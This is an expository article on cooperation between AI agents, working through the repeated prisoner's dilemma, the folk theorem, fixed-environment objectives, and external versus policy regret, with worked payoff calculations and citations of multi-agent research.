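# Cooperation between AI systems, and why agents that treat their environment as fixed fail to cooperate

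## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and when cooperation pays

AI systems now trade, write code and negotiate on behalf of different people and firms, so they meet other AI systems whose goals only partly overlap with theirs. Research on how such systems can cooperate takes most of its concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The central concept is the social dilemma, which *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) defines as a situation in which cooperation would leave every participant better off, but each can raise its own payoff at the expense of the rest. Climate change is one of its examples. A single nation adds little to the problem, so each has a reason to let the others cut their emissions without cutting its own.

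Self-interested agents can cooperate in a social dilemma if they expect to meet again, because each can make its future behavior depend on what the other does now. But an agent benefits from this only if its reasoning or training takes that dependence into account. Many standard methods for building learning systems instead treat other agents as a fixed part of the environment, like the layout of a maze, and two agents built this way usually end up acting selfishly towards each other.

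### A single round

Historians usually credit the prisoner's dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The accompanying story came from Albert Tucker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

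Without the story, the game has two players who each choose between two moves, in ignorance of the other's choice. To cooperate is to help the other at a cost to oneself, and to defect is to make the selfish move. The customary payoffs are those that the political scientist Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
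| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row, the second to the co-player (the other agent in the game).

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A best response is the choice with the highest payoff given the co-player's move, so defection is the row player's best response to either move. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the co-player does. The same holds for the column player, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

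This argument demands very little of the players. Neither has to predict the other, or even know the other's payoffs.

Most games have no dominant moves, so the usual solution concept for them is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. We can find the equilibria of the table by checking each cell for a player who would gain by changing its move alone. From mutual cooperation, either player gains by switching to defection (5 instead of 3). When only one player cooperates, that player gains by switching to defection (1 instead of 0). From mutual defection, a player who switches alone loses (0 instead of 1). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they switched to cooperation together.

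When the game repeats, it also matters that two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they each get from steady cooperation. If taking turns gave them at least as much, it would be odd to reserve the name "cooperation" for the 3, 3 cell.

"Cooperation" is a technical term here. Axelrod points out that cooperation between the players may be bad for everyone else. For example, two firms that both keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense.

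### Repetition

When the same two players meet repeatedly and remember what happened before, each chooses a policy rather than a single move. A policy is a rule that gives the player's move for every history it may have seen.

After each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. If δ is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average; in general the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). One can also read δ as a weight on the future, so that a payoff in the next round counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now. The two readings give the same mathematics. Axelrod has both in mind when he explains why the future counts for less than the present: players care less about later payoffs, and one of them may move away, die or go bankrupt before the next meeting. Either way, a player that gets 1 in every round collects

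1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ),

which is 10 when δ is 0.9.

Three policies are enough for most of the argument. Always-defect needs no explanation. Grim trigger cooperates until the co-player's first defection and then defects for ever. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the co-player's last move. (It owes its fame to two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran and that it won.)

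Suppose the co-player plays grim trigger. A player that cooperates throughout gets 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − δ). A player that defects at once gets 5 in the first round, and from then on faces a co-player that always defects, against which the best it can do is to defect too and collect 1 a round. Its total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

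Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a player gains immediately by defecting, and the denominator is the gap between the best payoff in the table and the payoff under punishment. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the answer, since the comparison is the same in every round that the players reach while still cooperating. So when δ is at least 1/2, two grim-trigger players are in a Nash equilibrium and cooperate in every round. This threshold is low, since a δ of 1/2 corresponds to a game of only two rounds on average. It is also the lowest threshold possible with these payoffs for cooperation by both players in every round. A player can always secure 1 by defecting, so no co-player can threaten a worse punishment than grim trigger does.

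Tit-for-tat forgives, and the forgiveness has a price. Against always-defect it does exactly what grim trigger does, so a player that means to defect for ever faces the same threshold of 1/2. But a player can also defect, accept the retaliation while cooperating, and thereby return tit-for-tat to cooperation in time to defect again. This player gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good when

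3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²), that is, 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, that is, δ ≥ 2/3.

Constant defection and alternation are the only deviations that need checking. Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round, so a player facing it is always in one of two positions, with the co-player about to either cooperate or defect. A plan needs only one choice for each position, and every such plan leads to constant cooperation, constant defection or alternation. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, constant defection does worse than cooperation against tit-for-tat, but alternation does better. At δ = 0.6, cooperation yields 7.5, constant defection 6.5 and alternation about 7.8.

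At δ = 0.9 cooperation is comfortably the best reply to both retaliating policies. The totals for the policy in each row are:

| Own policy | Against always-defect | Against grim trigger | Against tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-defect | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | 5.3 | 9.3 | 26.3 |

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are indistinguishable here, because neither is ever the first to defect. They come apart when something goes wrong.

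A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that the player making it would rather not carry out. Subgame perfection rules out such threats. Two policies form a subgame perfect equilibrium if they are best responses to each other after every possible history, including histories that the policies would never produce. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has no history, so the requirement adds nothing and mutual defection is subgame perfect.

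Grim trigger also passes when δ is at least 1/2. Once either player defects, both defect forever. Both then get lower payoffs than they would from cooperating, but neither can gain by switching to cooperation alone, because the other will defect whatever happens.

Tit-for-tat fails the test. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first then copies that, and they keep alternating, each scoring 5 in one round and 0 in the next, for an average of 2.5. If the wronged player had cooperated instead, both would have gone back to scoring 3 a round. This is the calculation above in reverse. Whenever δ exceeds 2/3, 3/(1 − δ) is more than 5/(1 − δ²), so retaliating is a mistake. A tit-for-tat player therefore does better not to carry out its threat when players are patient enough for cooperating with it to be worthwhile.

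Some of these ideas are as old as the game. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row and showed a draft of their report to John Nash, who replied with comments that the final report reproduced in a footnote. Nash distinguished games of fixed length from indefinite ones, noted that a chance of ending is equivalent to a discount on later payoffs, and described grim trigger as an equilibrium.

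### The folk theorem

Grim trigger supports steady cooperation, but the same threat can support many other patterns of play. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1, which a player can secure by defecting. (If players care only about their long-run average, getting exactly 1 is enough.) In the proof, each player follows its part in some pattern of play under the threat of punishment for departing from it.

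The folk theorem got its name because nobody quite knows whose idea it was. Several game theorists in the 1950s conjectured that rational players could cooperate if the game went on long enough. Robert Aumann gave the first precise and general proof in 1959, according to the background paper for his economics Nobel Prize (2005). He assumed that players care about their average payoff over an infinite future. In 1971 James Friedman proved a version for players who discount the future, covering outcomes that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the single round. The theorem was later shown to hold under subgame perfection too, which wasn't obvious because punishing can hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version of this result for sufficiently patient players who discount.

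The theorem is only partly good news about cooperation, although people often cite it as good news. It shows that cooperation among selfish players can be stable, but also that many other arrangements can be. Suppose one player always cooperates while its co-player defects in every second round, so that they average 1.5 and 4 per round respectively. If any departure from this pattern brings permanent mutual defection, then at δ = 0.9 neither player can gain by departing. The exploited player goes along because 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. For any fraction between none and all, there is also an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of the rounds.

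Always-defect is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every value of δ, because cooperating with a co-player that will defect regardless lowers a player's payoff by 1 each time and brings no later benefit. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents in social dilemmas, uses grim-trigger policies to prove a version of the folk theorem in which repetition can support any outcome that everyone strictly prefers to an equilibrium of the single round. It also notes that unconditional defection by everyone remains subgame perfect.

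The theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. Axelrod proves that when δ is high enough, no policy is best against every co-player. The best reply to always-defect is to defect from the start, while the best reply to grim trigger is never to defect. No policy can do both, because it must choose its first move before it has seen anything the co-player does. The best first move therefore depends on what the player expects of the co-player.

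Suppose a player at δ = 0.9 must choose between always-defect and grim trigger, and believes that its co-player has picked one of the same two. In the table of totals, grim trigger loses 1 point relative to always-defect if the co-player always defects (9 against 10) and gains 16 if the co-player plays grim trigger (30 against 14). Grim trigger therefore has the higher expected total if the chance of meeting grim trigger exceeds 1 in 17. Equilibrium theory doesn't guarantee even this small amount of trust. If each player is sure that the other will defect, both are right, and each gets 10 points.

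### A known last round

All of this assumed that another round might always follow. Suppose instead that both players know the game will last exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there is no later round to influence, so both defect, as they would in a single-round game. In round 99 they know that both will defect in round 100 whatever they do now, so cooperating would gain them nothing later, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, proves that defection in every round is the only subgame perfect equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma of any known length.

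The induction works even if the players don't know the exact length of the game. It can start from any upper limit that both players know, provided each also knows that the other knows it. Every real relationship may have such a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years, so he cannot have more than 10¹² dealings with any customer. The usual model has no upper limit, because δ, the chance of another round, stays the same however long the players have gone on. Experimenters get the same effect by tossing a biased coin after each round. Tewolde and colleagues use δ = 0.8, so their agents play five rounds on average and never know which is the last.

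Researchers disagree about how seriously to take backward induction. People in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. The argument also requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. Even after ninety rounds of mutual cooperation, a player must still believe that the co-player will defect in the next. A little doubt is enough to make the argument fail. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks there is some chance that its co-player is committed to tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both defect only near the end. Fudenberg and Maskin extended this result, showing that a long finite game with slight uncertainty about the players' payoffs can come close to any result that the folk theorem allows, including the bad ones.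 Doubt therefore makes cooperation possible again, but it also brings back the problem of which equilibrium the players will reach.

### Agents that learn and agents that read

The players so far have been ideal reasoners who know the payoffs and work out their best responses, but the AI systems in this field find their policies in other ways.

A reinforcement learner is a program that improves a policy by trial and error. It starts with a more or less arbitrary policy, such as cooperating half the time after any history. After each move it receives a number called the reward, which in this game is its payoff. It then adjusts the policy so that moves followed by high total reward become more likely and other moves less likely, and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. It doesn't need a payoff table or a theory of its co-player. The simplest case is a co-player with a fixed policy.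 *Cooperative Agents*, part of an introductory course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a simple method for this case, which is to let the agent play a hundred or a thousand times with different policies and keep the one with the highest average payoff. Against a fixed tit-for-tat co-player at δ = 0.9, such a learner would keep cooperation, because steady cooperation earns 30 on average, compared with 26.3 for alternation and 14 for always-defect. Against a fixed always-defect co-player, it would keep defection. If the co-player is also learning, these averages change while the learner is still measuring them.

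A language-model agent can play a game without being trained on it. A large language model is a neural network that its developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation and writes an action, the software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The action may be a web search, a line of code, an offer to a supplier or a move in a game. Tewolde and colleagues describe the game to each model in words, instruct it to maximise its total points, and show it what both players did in the last three rounds. Most of their models reason in writing before they answer. Nothing in the model's network has to change while it plays. Its policy is whatever it writes in reply to each history, so it can retaliate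 or forgive within a game without learning in the reinforcement learner's sense.

In the repeated game, either kind of agent has an incentive to cooperate only because its move now changes its co-player's later moves. If the co-player's moves were a list fixed in advance, defecting would earn 5 instead of 3 in every round where the list had "cooperate", and 1 instead of 0 in every round where it had "defect". Defecting throughout would then be the best response at any δ, even for an agent that cared about the distant future as much as the present. Against grim trigger or tit-for-tat, however, an agent can earn 30 points by cooperating, while constant defection earns 14, because today's choices, in Axelrod's words, "can also influence the later choices of the players".

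## What an agent holds fixed when it evaluates its own choices

To compare cooperating with defecting, an agent has to estimate the outcome of each, and its estimates depend on what it assumes would stay the same. Constant defection against tit-for-tat earns 14 points when δ is 0.9, but an agent that assumed its co-player would keep cooperating regardless would expect 50.

A fixed-environment objective scores an agent's choices while holding some part of its co-players' behavior constant. Let U(x, y) be the agent's payoff when it behaves in way x and its co-player behaves in way y. The co-player's behavior may depend on the agent's, so write it as y(x). If the agent switches from x to x′, it will get U(x′, y(x′)). Under a fixed-environment objective, it expects U(x′, y(x)), the payoff of its new behavior against the co-player's old behavior. These are equal only when the co-player's response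 to the switch doesn't affect the agent's payoff.

When behavior can change by small amounts, as a probability of cooperating can, the error is a missing term in a derivative:

dU/dx = ∂U/∂x + (∂U/∂y)(dy/dx).

The first term on the right is the effect of changing x while the co-player stays the same. The second is the effect of changing x through the co-player's response. An agent with a fixed-environment objective follows the first term and drops the second. Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* compares this to a "stop-gradient", an instruction in neural-network software that makes training ignore one of the ways a quantity affects the result.

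The definition doesn't specify what y stands for. It could be a list of moves, a policy or a way of learning, and whether the agent defects depends on which one it is.

### One question, four answers

Suppose an agent and a tit-for-tat co-player have cooperated so far, and δ is 0.9. The agent considers defecting now and cooperating in every later round. If it cooperates throughout, it gets 30.

| What the agent holds constant | Expected total if it defects once | Recommendation |
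| --- | --- | --- |
| The co-player's moves | 32 | Defect |
| The co-player's policy | 29.3 | Cooperate |
| The co-player's learning rule | 5, if one defection turns the co-player to always-defect | Depends on the rule |
| Nothing (the co-player is a copy of the agent) | 28 | Cooperate |

An agent that holds the co-player's moves constant assumes that a co-player who was going to cooperate in every later round will still do so after the agent defects. By this reasoning, defecting now earns the agent 5 instead of 3 and doesn't reduce its later payoffs. The same is true in every later round, which is how the agent arrives at 50. Because defection always earns a higher payoff against fixed moves, the agent defects at any δ and against every co-player.

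A policy includes reactions, so an agent that holds tit-for-tat's policy fixed expects it to retaliate. If the agent defects once and then cooperates, its payoffs are 5 now, 0 in the next round and 3 in each round after that. It gains 2 at once and loses 3 a round later, so a single defection is worthwhile only if δ is below 2/3, the same threshold as for alternation. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is an ordinary single-agent problem with two situations, in which tit-for-tat is about to either cooperate or defect, depending on the agent's own last move. At δ = 0.9, the first situation is worth 30 points to an agent that plays well and the second is worth 27. Defecting therefore gains 2 and loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent does better to cooperate even if it regards tit-for-tat as a machine.

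The co-player may also be learning, so tit-for-tat may be only its current policy. An agent can then hold fixed how the co-player revises its policy, and the value of defecting depends on that rule. If being exploited once makes the co-player switch to always-defect, an agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 5 in total. If it keeps defecting, which is its best reply to the switch, it still gets only 14.

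Learning also matters while nobody is defecting. Against a co-player that will always play tit-for-tat, an agent does equally well by cooperating unconditionally and by playing tit-for-tat itself. But if the co-player experiments, unconditional cooperation does worse, because the co-player will discover that it can get 50 points instead of 30 by exploiting it. An agent that considers what its co-player will learn, which researchers call a learning-aware agent, therefore has a good reason to stay ready to retaliate. An agent that holds its co-player's policy constant has no such reason.

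Strictly speaking, a policy together with a rule for revising it is a more complicated policy. Tit-for-tat that switches to always-defect after it is first exploited plays like grim trigger against this agent. Separating the policy from the rule is useful because learning systems usually evaluate their choices over a limited period, such as one game in a long series, and treat the co-player's policy as constant within it. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces a solution concept for the longer term, the active equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy or its learning rule, given the others' policies and learning rules. *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (2022) shows that Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the learning rules leave every policy unchanged.

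In the cases so far, something about the co-player stayed the same whatever the agent did. That may be false if the co-player is a copy of the agent, running the same program on the same information. When the agent defects, its copy presumably defects too, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. They lose this in the current round, so they would lose it even if the round were the last. People rarely face this situation, but Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that copying is normal for software, and that different people may use copies of one program to act for them.

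Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should reason this way, since its move is evidence of the copy's move but doesn't cause it. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because it counts only the effects of a choice. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because it evaluates a choice by what the agent could expect if it learned that it had made that choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reaches the evidential answer with embedded agents, which predict their own actions along with the rest of the world.

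### Does mutual defection follow?

The argument that agents with fixed-environment objectives end up defecting has three premises:

1. The agent scores its choices while holding its co-players' behavior fixed.
2. On that scoring, defection beats cooperation.
3. The agent's learning or reasoning moves it towards whatever scores better.

If all three are true of both players, both end up defecting. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, make a broad version of this case. They say that most AI development takes three things for granted: that the environment doesn't depend on the agent's policy, that it will be the same after deployment as in training, and that other agents are part of it, there to be predicted. They illustrate the danger with imaginary booking systems that reserve phantom tables for their users. The restaurants'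 systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without dinner although the restaurants are fully booked and have empty tables. (By "cooperation" they mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, so their conclusion covers much more than the prisoner's dilemma.)

Whether AI systems hold their co-players' behavior fixed depends on what "behavior" means, and Trivedi and colleagues use two meanings. In words, they describe an environment that does not respond to what the agent does, which would be a fixed list of moves. In their mathematics, the fixed thing is P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, and it allows the environment to react to every action, provided that it always reacts in the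 same way. Tit-for-tat meets that condition. A reinforcement learner that gets credit for later rewards can therefore learn that defection provokes retaliation while still holding its co-player's policy fixed.

An agent that gets credit only for the current round's reward is in effect holding its co-player's moves fixed. Demski suspects that training normally produces some cutoff of this kind. His rough intuition is that a system learns by doing roughly the same thing many times and getting feedback on each attempt, so it receives no credit for effects outside that attempt. This doesn't settle where the cutoff falls, because one attempt could be a whole repeated game, and then the co-player's reactions within that game would count.

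Defection always scores better if the agent holds the other players' moves fixed, but it may not if the agent holds their policies fixed. Nash equilibrium also holds policies fixed, so no player considers how the others would revise theirs. Garrido-Merchán describes it as freezing everyone else, which leaves the remaining player with an ordinary single-agent problem, and checking that the player has already solved it. Two grim-trigger players are in a Nash equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2, and they cooperate in every round. Agents that treat their environment as fixed therefore don't always have to defect.

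The claim that agents fail to cooperate when they treat their environment as fixed probably seems plausible because it holds in the single-round game. A policy there is just a move, so an agent defects whether it holds the other player's move or policy fixed. The same happens in a repeated game between players with no memory, since neither can react to the other's moves. Once policies can react, whether the claim holds depends on what the agent holds fixed. Agents that hold the other player's moves fixed defect at any discount factor δ. Agents that hold the other player's policy fixed may end up in any of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows, of which mutual defection is only one.

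*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) provides a test case. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of how much each move is worth in each situation and usually makes the move with the higher estimate. The paper's learners remember only the previous round, which leaves 16 possible policies. In the idealised version, each learner faces a fixed environment at every step, consisting of the dilemma and the co-player's current policy, and moves towards the best reply. Depending on the payoffs and on δ, up to three policies can be in equilibrium with themselves, even though all three premises would seem to apply. These policies are always-defect; a relative of grim trigger that cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation; and win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. When Meylahn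 and Schäfer simulated actual Q-learners that never stopped experimenting, the learners spent most of their time on cooperative policies under some settings and on defection under others.

(With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, win-stay, lose-shift just misses being an equilibrium. A player that defects against it gets 5 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, instead of 3 and 3. The sum is the same, but the larger payoff comes first.)

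The remaining premise is that agents move towards what scores better. For agents that hold the co-player's moves fixed, this completes the argument. Defection scores better against any moves, so these agents always move towards it, however much the co-player changes. For agents that hold the co-player's policy fixed, the direction depends on what that policy currently is, and if both agents are learning, it keeps changing. Garrido-Merchán concludes that treating other agents as part of the environment is exact only while they stay the same. Once they learn, it is wrong, because an agent's past experience then describes policies the others no longer follow.

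Where such learners end up therefore depends on where they start, and the usual starting point favors defection. A new learner usually cooperates half the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Against it, defection earns an average of 3 a round and cooperation earns 1.5, at any δ. Two new learners will therefore both begin by learning to defect, and once both defect regularly, defection is each one's best reply to the other. Mutual defection is likely but not guaranteed, because they can still escape it if one happens to become a retaliator before the other has given up cooperating.

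Trivedi and colleagues also have a formal result, and it too is conditional. They split the effect of a policy change into the same two terms as the derivative above, and show that an AI system can do better in training and worse in deployment if other agents' adaptation harms it and is strong enough. The result assumes this harm, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a co-player's adaptation may just as well help, for instance when the co-player responds to cooperation with more cooperation.

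### Impatience, poor prediction and selfishness

Impatience can also cause defection. An agent with a δ below 1/2 defects against grim trigger even if it foresees the punishment, because the punishment comes too late to outweigh the immediate gain. An agent that holds its co-player's moves fixed doesn't foresee any punishment, and its mistake grows with its patience. If the co-player has been cooperating, the agent expects constant defection to earn 2/(1 − δ) more points than constant cooperation, which is 20 at δ = 0.9 and 200 at δ = 0.99.

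An impatient agent and a patient agent that holds others' moves fixed behave the same way in the prisoner's dilemma, but not everywhere else. The patient agent would store grain for the winter, since its grain supply doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. It wouldn't keep a promise to secure the next deal, because that deal depends on how others react. Making an agent care more about the future therefore helps it cooperate only if impatience was the problem.

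An agent can predict accurately and still fail to cooperate. Suppose it meets tit-for-tat and predicts one round ahead. It correctly predicts cooperation in the first round and defects. It then correctly predicts defection in every later round and keeps defecting, collecting 14 points in total. It never predicts what the co-player would do next if the agent cooperated instead.

Methods that improve an agent's predictions may therefore do nothing to solve this problem. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning methods into five categories by how they deal with co-players that change. The simplest methods ignore the change. Those in the next category forget old observations to keep up with the co-player's current behavior. The most sophisticated methods model the co-player as an agent that is also modelling them. A learner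 that only forgets old observations will track a changing co-player more accurately than one that ignores the change, but it still treats the changes as independent of its own moves.

Meulemans and colleagues describe a much stronger predictor, an idealised agent that considers many hypotheses about its surroundings, including how other agents learn, and weighs them by the evidence. If the true hypothesis is among them, the agent's forecasts become accurate even though the other agents keep changing, so it can take account of what they will learn from its behavior. But it still defects against an exact copy of itself, because it treats its own choice as independent of the copy's.

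Trivedi and colleagues doubt that prediction could ever be good enough. They argue that a widely deployed AI system creates situations for which there is no past data, that people change their behavior when they know it is being predicted, and that the joint behavior of many different parties is too complex to compute. They add that an open society shouldn't accept a system that steers everyone by prediction, even if it could. This last objection concerns legitimacy, and an agent that cooperates very well might still fail on it. The other objections make exact prediction look hopeless, but cooperation often requires much less than exact prediction. At δ = 0.9, an agent that defects once and then replies as well as it can gains 2 points if a cooperating co-player doesn't react, and loses 16 if the co-player stops cooperating for good. The agent should therefore cooperate if the chance of losing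 the co-player's cooperation is more than 1 in 9. It can be very unsure how the co-player will react, as long as it takes the possibility of a reaction into account.

Conitzer and Oesterheld show that two agents can want almost exactly the same thing and still prevent each other from getting it, so selfishness doesn't seem to fully explain why agents fail to cooperate. It does matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that valued both players' points equally would cooperate even while holding the co-player's move fixed. Cooperating gives the pair 6 points instead of 5 if the co-player cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if it defects.

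In their example, two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses the quality of its own part, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, so its overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. People want the overall quality to be high, and so do the agents, because each gets a payoff equal to it. The agent that chose the lower number also gets a bonus of 4, which the two split if they chose the same number. The game is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994.

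If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one of them goes down to 6, the overall quality drops to 6, but that agent now gets the whole bonus and ends up with 10. The other is left with 6 and does best to go down to 5. An agent's payoffs against some of the choices its co-player could make are:

| Co-player's quality | Match it | Go one lower | Choose 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
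| 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | not possible | 0 |

Choosing one lower than the other agent loses 1 point of quality and gains 2 points of bonus, so it is the best reply to every choice except 0. The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose 0. Each then gets 2 instead of 9, and the people who use the service get nothing.

Quality also falls to 0 when the bonus is arbitrarily small relative to the scale, provided the agents can choose quality in fine enough steps. With steps of 0.01 and a bonus of 0.04, an agent that undercuts loses 0.01 and gains 0.02. The equilibrium changes only if the bonus is removed entirely. Every pair of equal choices is then an equilibrium, including 7 and 7, but 0 and 0 remains one because neither agent can raise the overall quality alone.

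Conitzer and Oesterheld say, without giving a proof, that typical learning methods that consider only the learner's own payoff would converge to 0. Their remark concerns a single round, where each agent compares its options while the co-player's number stays fixed. Suppose instead that the game repeats and both agents play a version of grim trigger, choosing 7 until someone goes lower and 0 from then on. An agent that undercuts gets 10 once and then 2 a round, while an agent that keeps its quality up gets 9 a round. Keeping quality up is at least as good if δ is at least (10 − 9)/(10 − 2) = 1/8, compared with 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma. With goals this similar, the agents can sustain the best quality even if they give future rounds little weight. But they must take each other's reactions into account, because if each holds the other's numbers fixed, undercutting looks better at every δ.

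## Why minimising regret against fixed moves leads to defection

Agents that reason as if their co-player's moves were fixed choose to defect. Agents that learn can also end up defecting, because the usual measure of success in online learning (the study of repeated decisions under uncertainty) treats those moves as fixed too.

The measure is external regret: how much more the best single action would have earned had the co-player's moves stayed the same. If the agent plays a₁, a₂, … and its co-player b₁, b₂, …, its external regret after T rounds is

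R(T) = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where u is the agent's payoff and both sums run over all T rounds. The same bₜ appears in both sums, so the formula compares the agent's play with an alternative to which the co-player never reacts. A learner has "no regret" if R(T) grows more slowly than T, so that its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Researchers like this standard because simple algorithms meet it against any sequence of moves, even one that an adversary picks. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes one called exponential weights. The learner keeps a tally of what each action would have earned so far. It then picks each action with a probability proportional to (1 + ε)^(tally/h), where h is the highest possible payoff and ε sets the speed of learning. With k actions, T rounds and a well-chosen ε, its expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln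 k / T).

### The proof

In any round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection earns 2 more than cooperation if the co-player cooperates and 1 more if the co-player defects. So each cooperative move adds 2 or 1 to the agent's regret against always-defect, and each defection adds nothing. An agent that has cooperated K times therefore has an external regret between K and 2K.

If the agent's regret grows more slowly than T, then so does K, and the agent cooperates in a vanishing share of the rounds. The proof uses neither δ nor any assumption about the co-player, which might be playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or anything else. Since regret is at most 2K, the converse also holds, so in this game an agent has no external regret exactly when it almost always defects.

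For exponential weights with h = 5 and two actions, the bound on expected regret after 10,000 rounds is 0.083 per round, so the learner cooperates in at most 8.3% of rounds on average. After a million rounds, that limit falls to 0.83%. Cooperation becomes rare because, whatever either player does, the tally for defection grows by at least 1 more than the tally for cooperation in every round. If ε is 0.1, the odds of defecting are at least 6.7 to 1 after 100 rounds and more than 13,000 to 1 after 500.

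Hartline treats this as a flaw only in some settings. Two sellers whose algorithms have low regret can't keep prices high together, so a regulator might want to require such algorithms.

### A hundred rounds of tit-for-tat

Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet for 100 rounds. They cooperate throughout and earn 300 each. Against a fixed record of 100 cooperations, always-defect would have earned 500, so each player has an external regret of 200. But neither player could have earned 500, because the real co-player retaliates. Always-defect would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104.

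Policy regret uses the second comparison. It is how much more another way of playing would have earned, counting how the co-player would have reacted. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced it after arguing that the standard definition is inadequate once an adversary can adapt. Their basic version, like external regret, compares the agent with single actions repeated throughout:

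P(T) = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ(a, …, a)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

Here bₜ(a, …, a) is the move the co-player would have made in round t if the agent had played a all along. The two measures rank the same play in opposite orders:

| Play against tit-for-tat, 100 rounds | Earned | External regret | Policy regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | 250 | 50 | 50 |
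| Always-defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

The conflict doesn't depend on this choice of policies. To have low policy regret against tit-for-tat, an agent must average nearly 3 a round. It can do that only by cooperating nearly always, which leaves its external regret close to 2 a round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial environment to prove that such conflicts exist. An agent chooses each round whether to stay or leave. Staying pays ½ if the agent also stayed in the last two rounds. Leaving at that point pays 1, but the agent then gets nothing until it has stayed for two rounds again. Staying for good is the best plan, yet going by the record, leaving would have paid twice as much in every round. An agent can keep its external regret low only by earning almost nothing.

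The same paper shows that low external regret implies low policy regret if both players use stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if a few different recent moves by the co-player would barely change what it does next, as is the case for exponential weights. The two measures agree here because policy regret counts the co-player's reactions, and a stable co-player hardly reacts. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners defect almost always and have almost no regret of either kind, although each earns 1 a round instead of the 3 it would earn if both cooperated. Neither could have done better alone, because a co-player that minimises external regret will defect whatever the agent does, and the best reply to that is defection.

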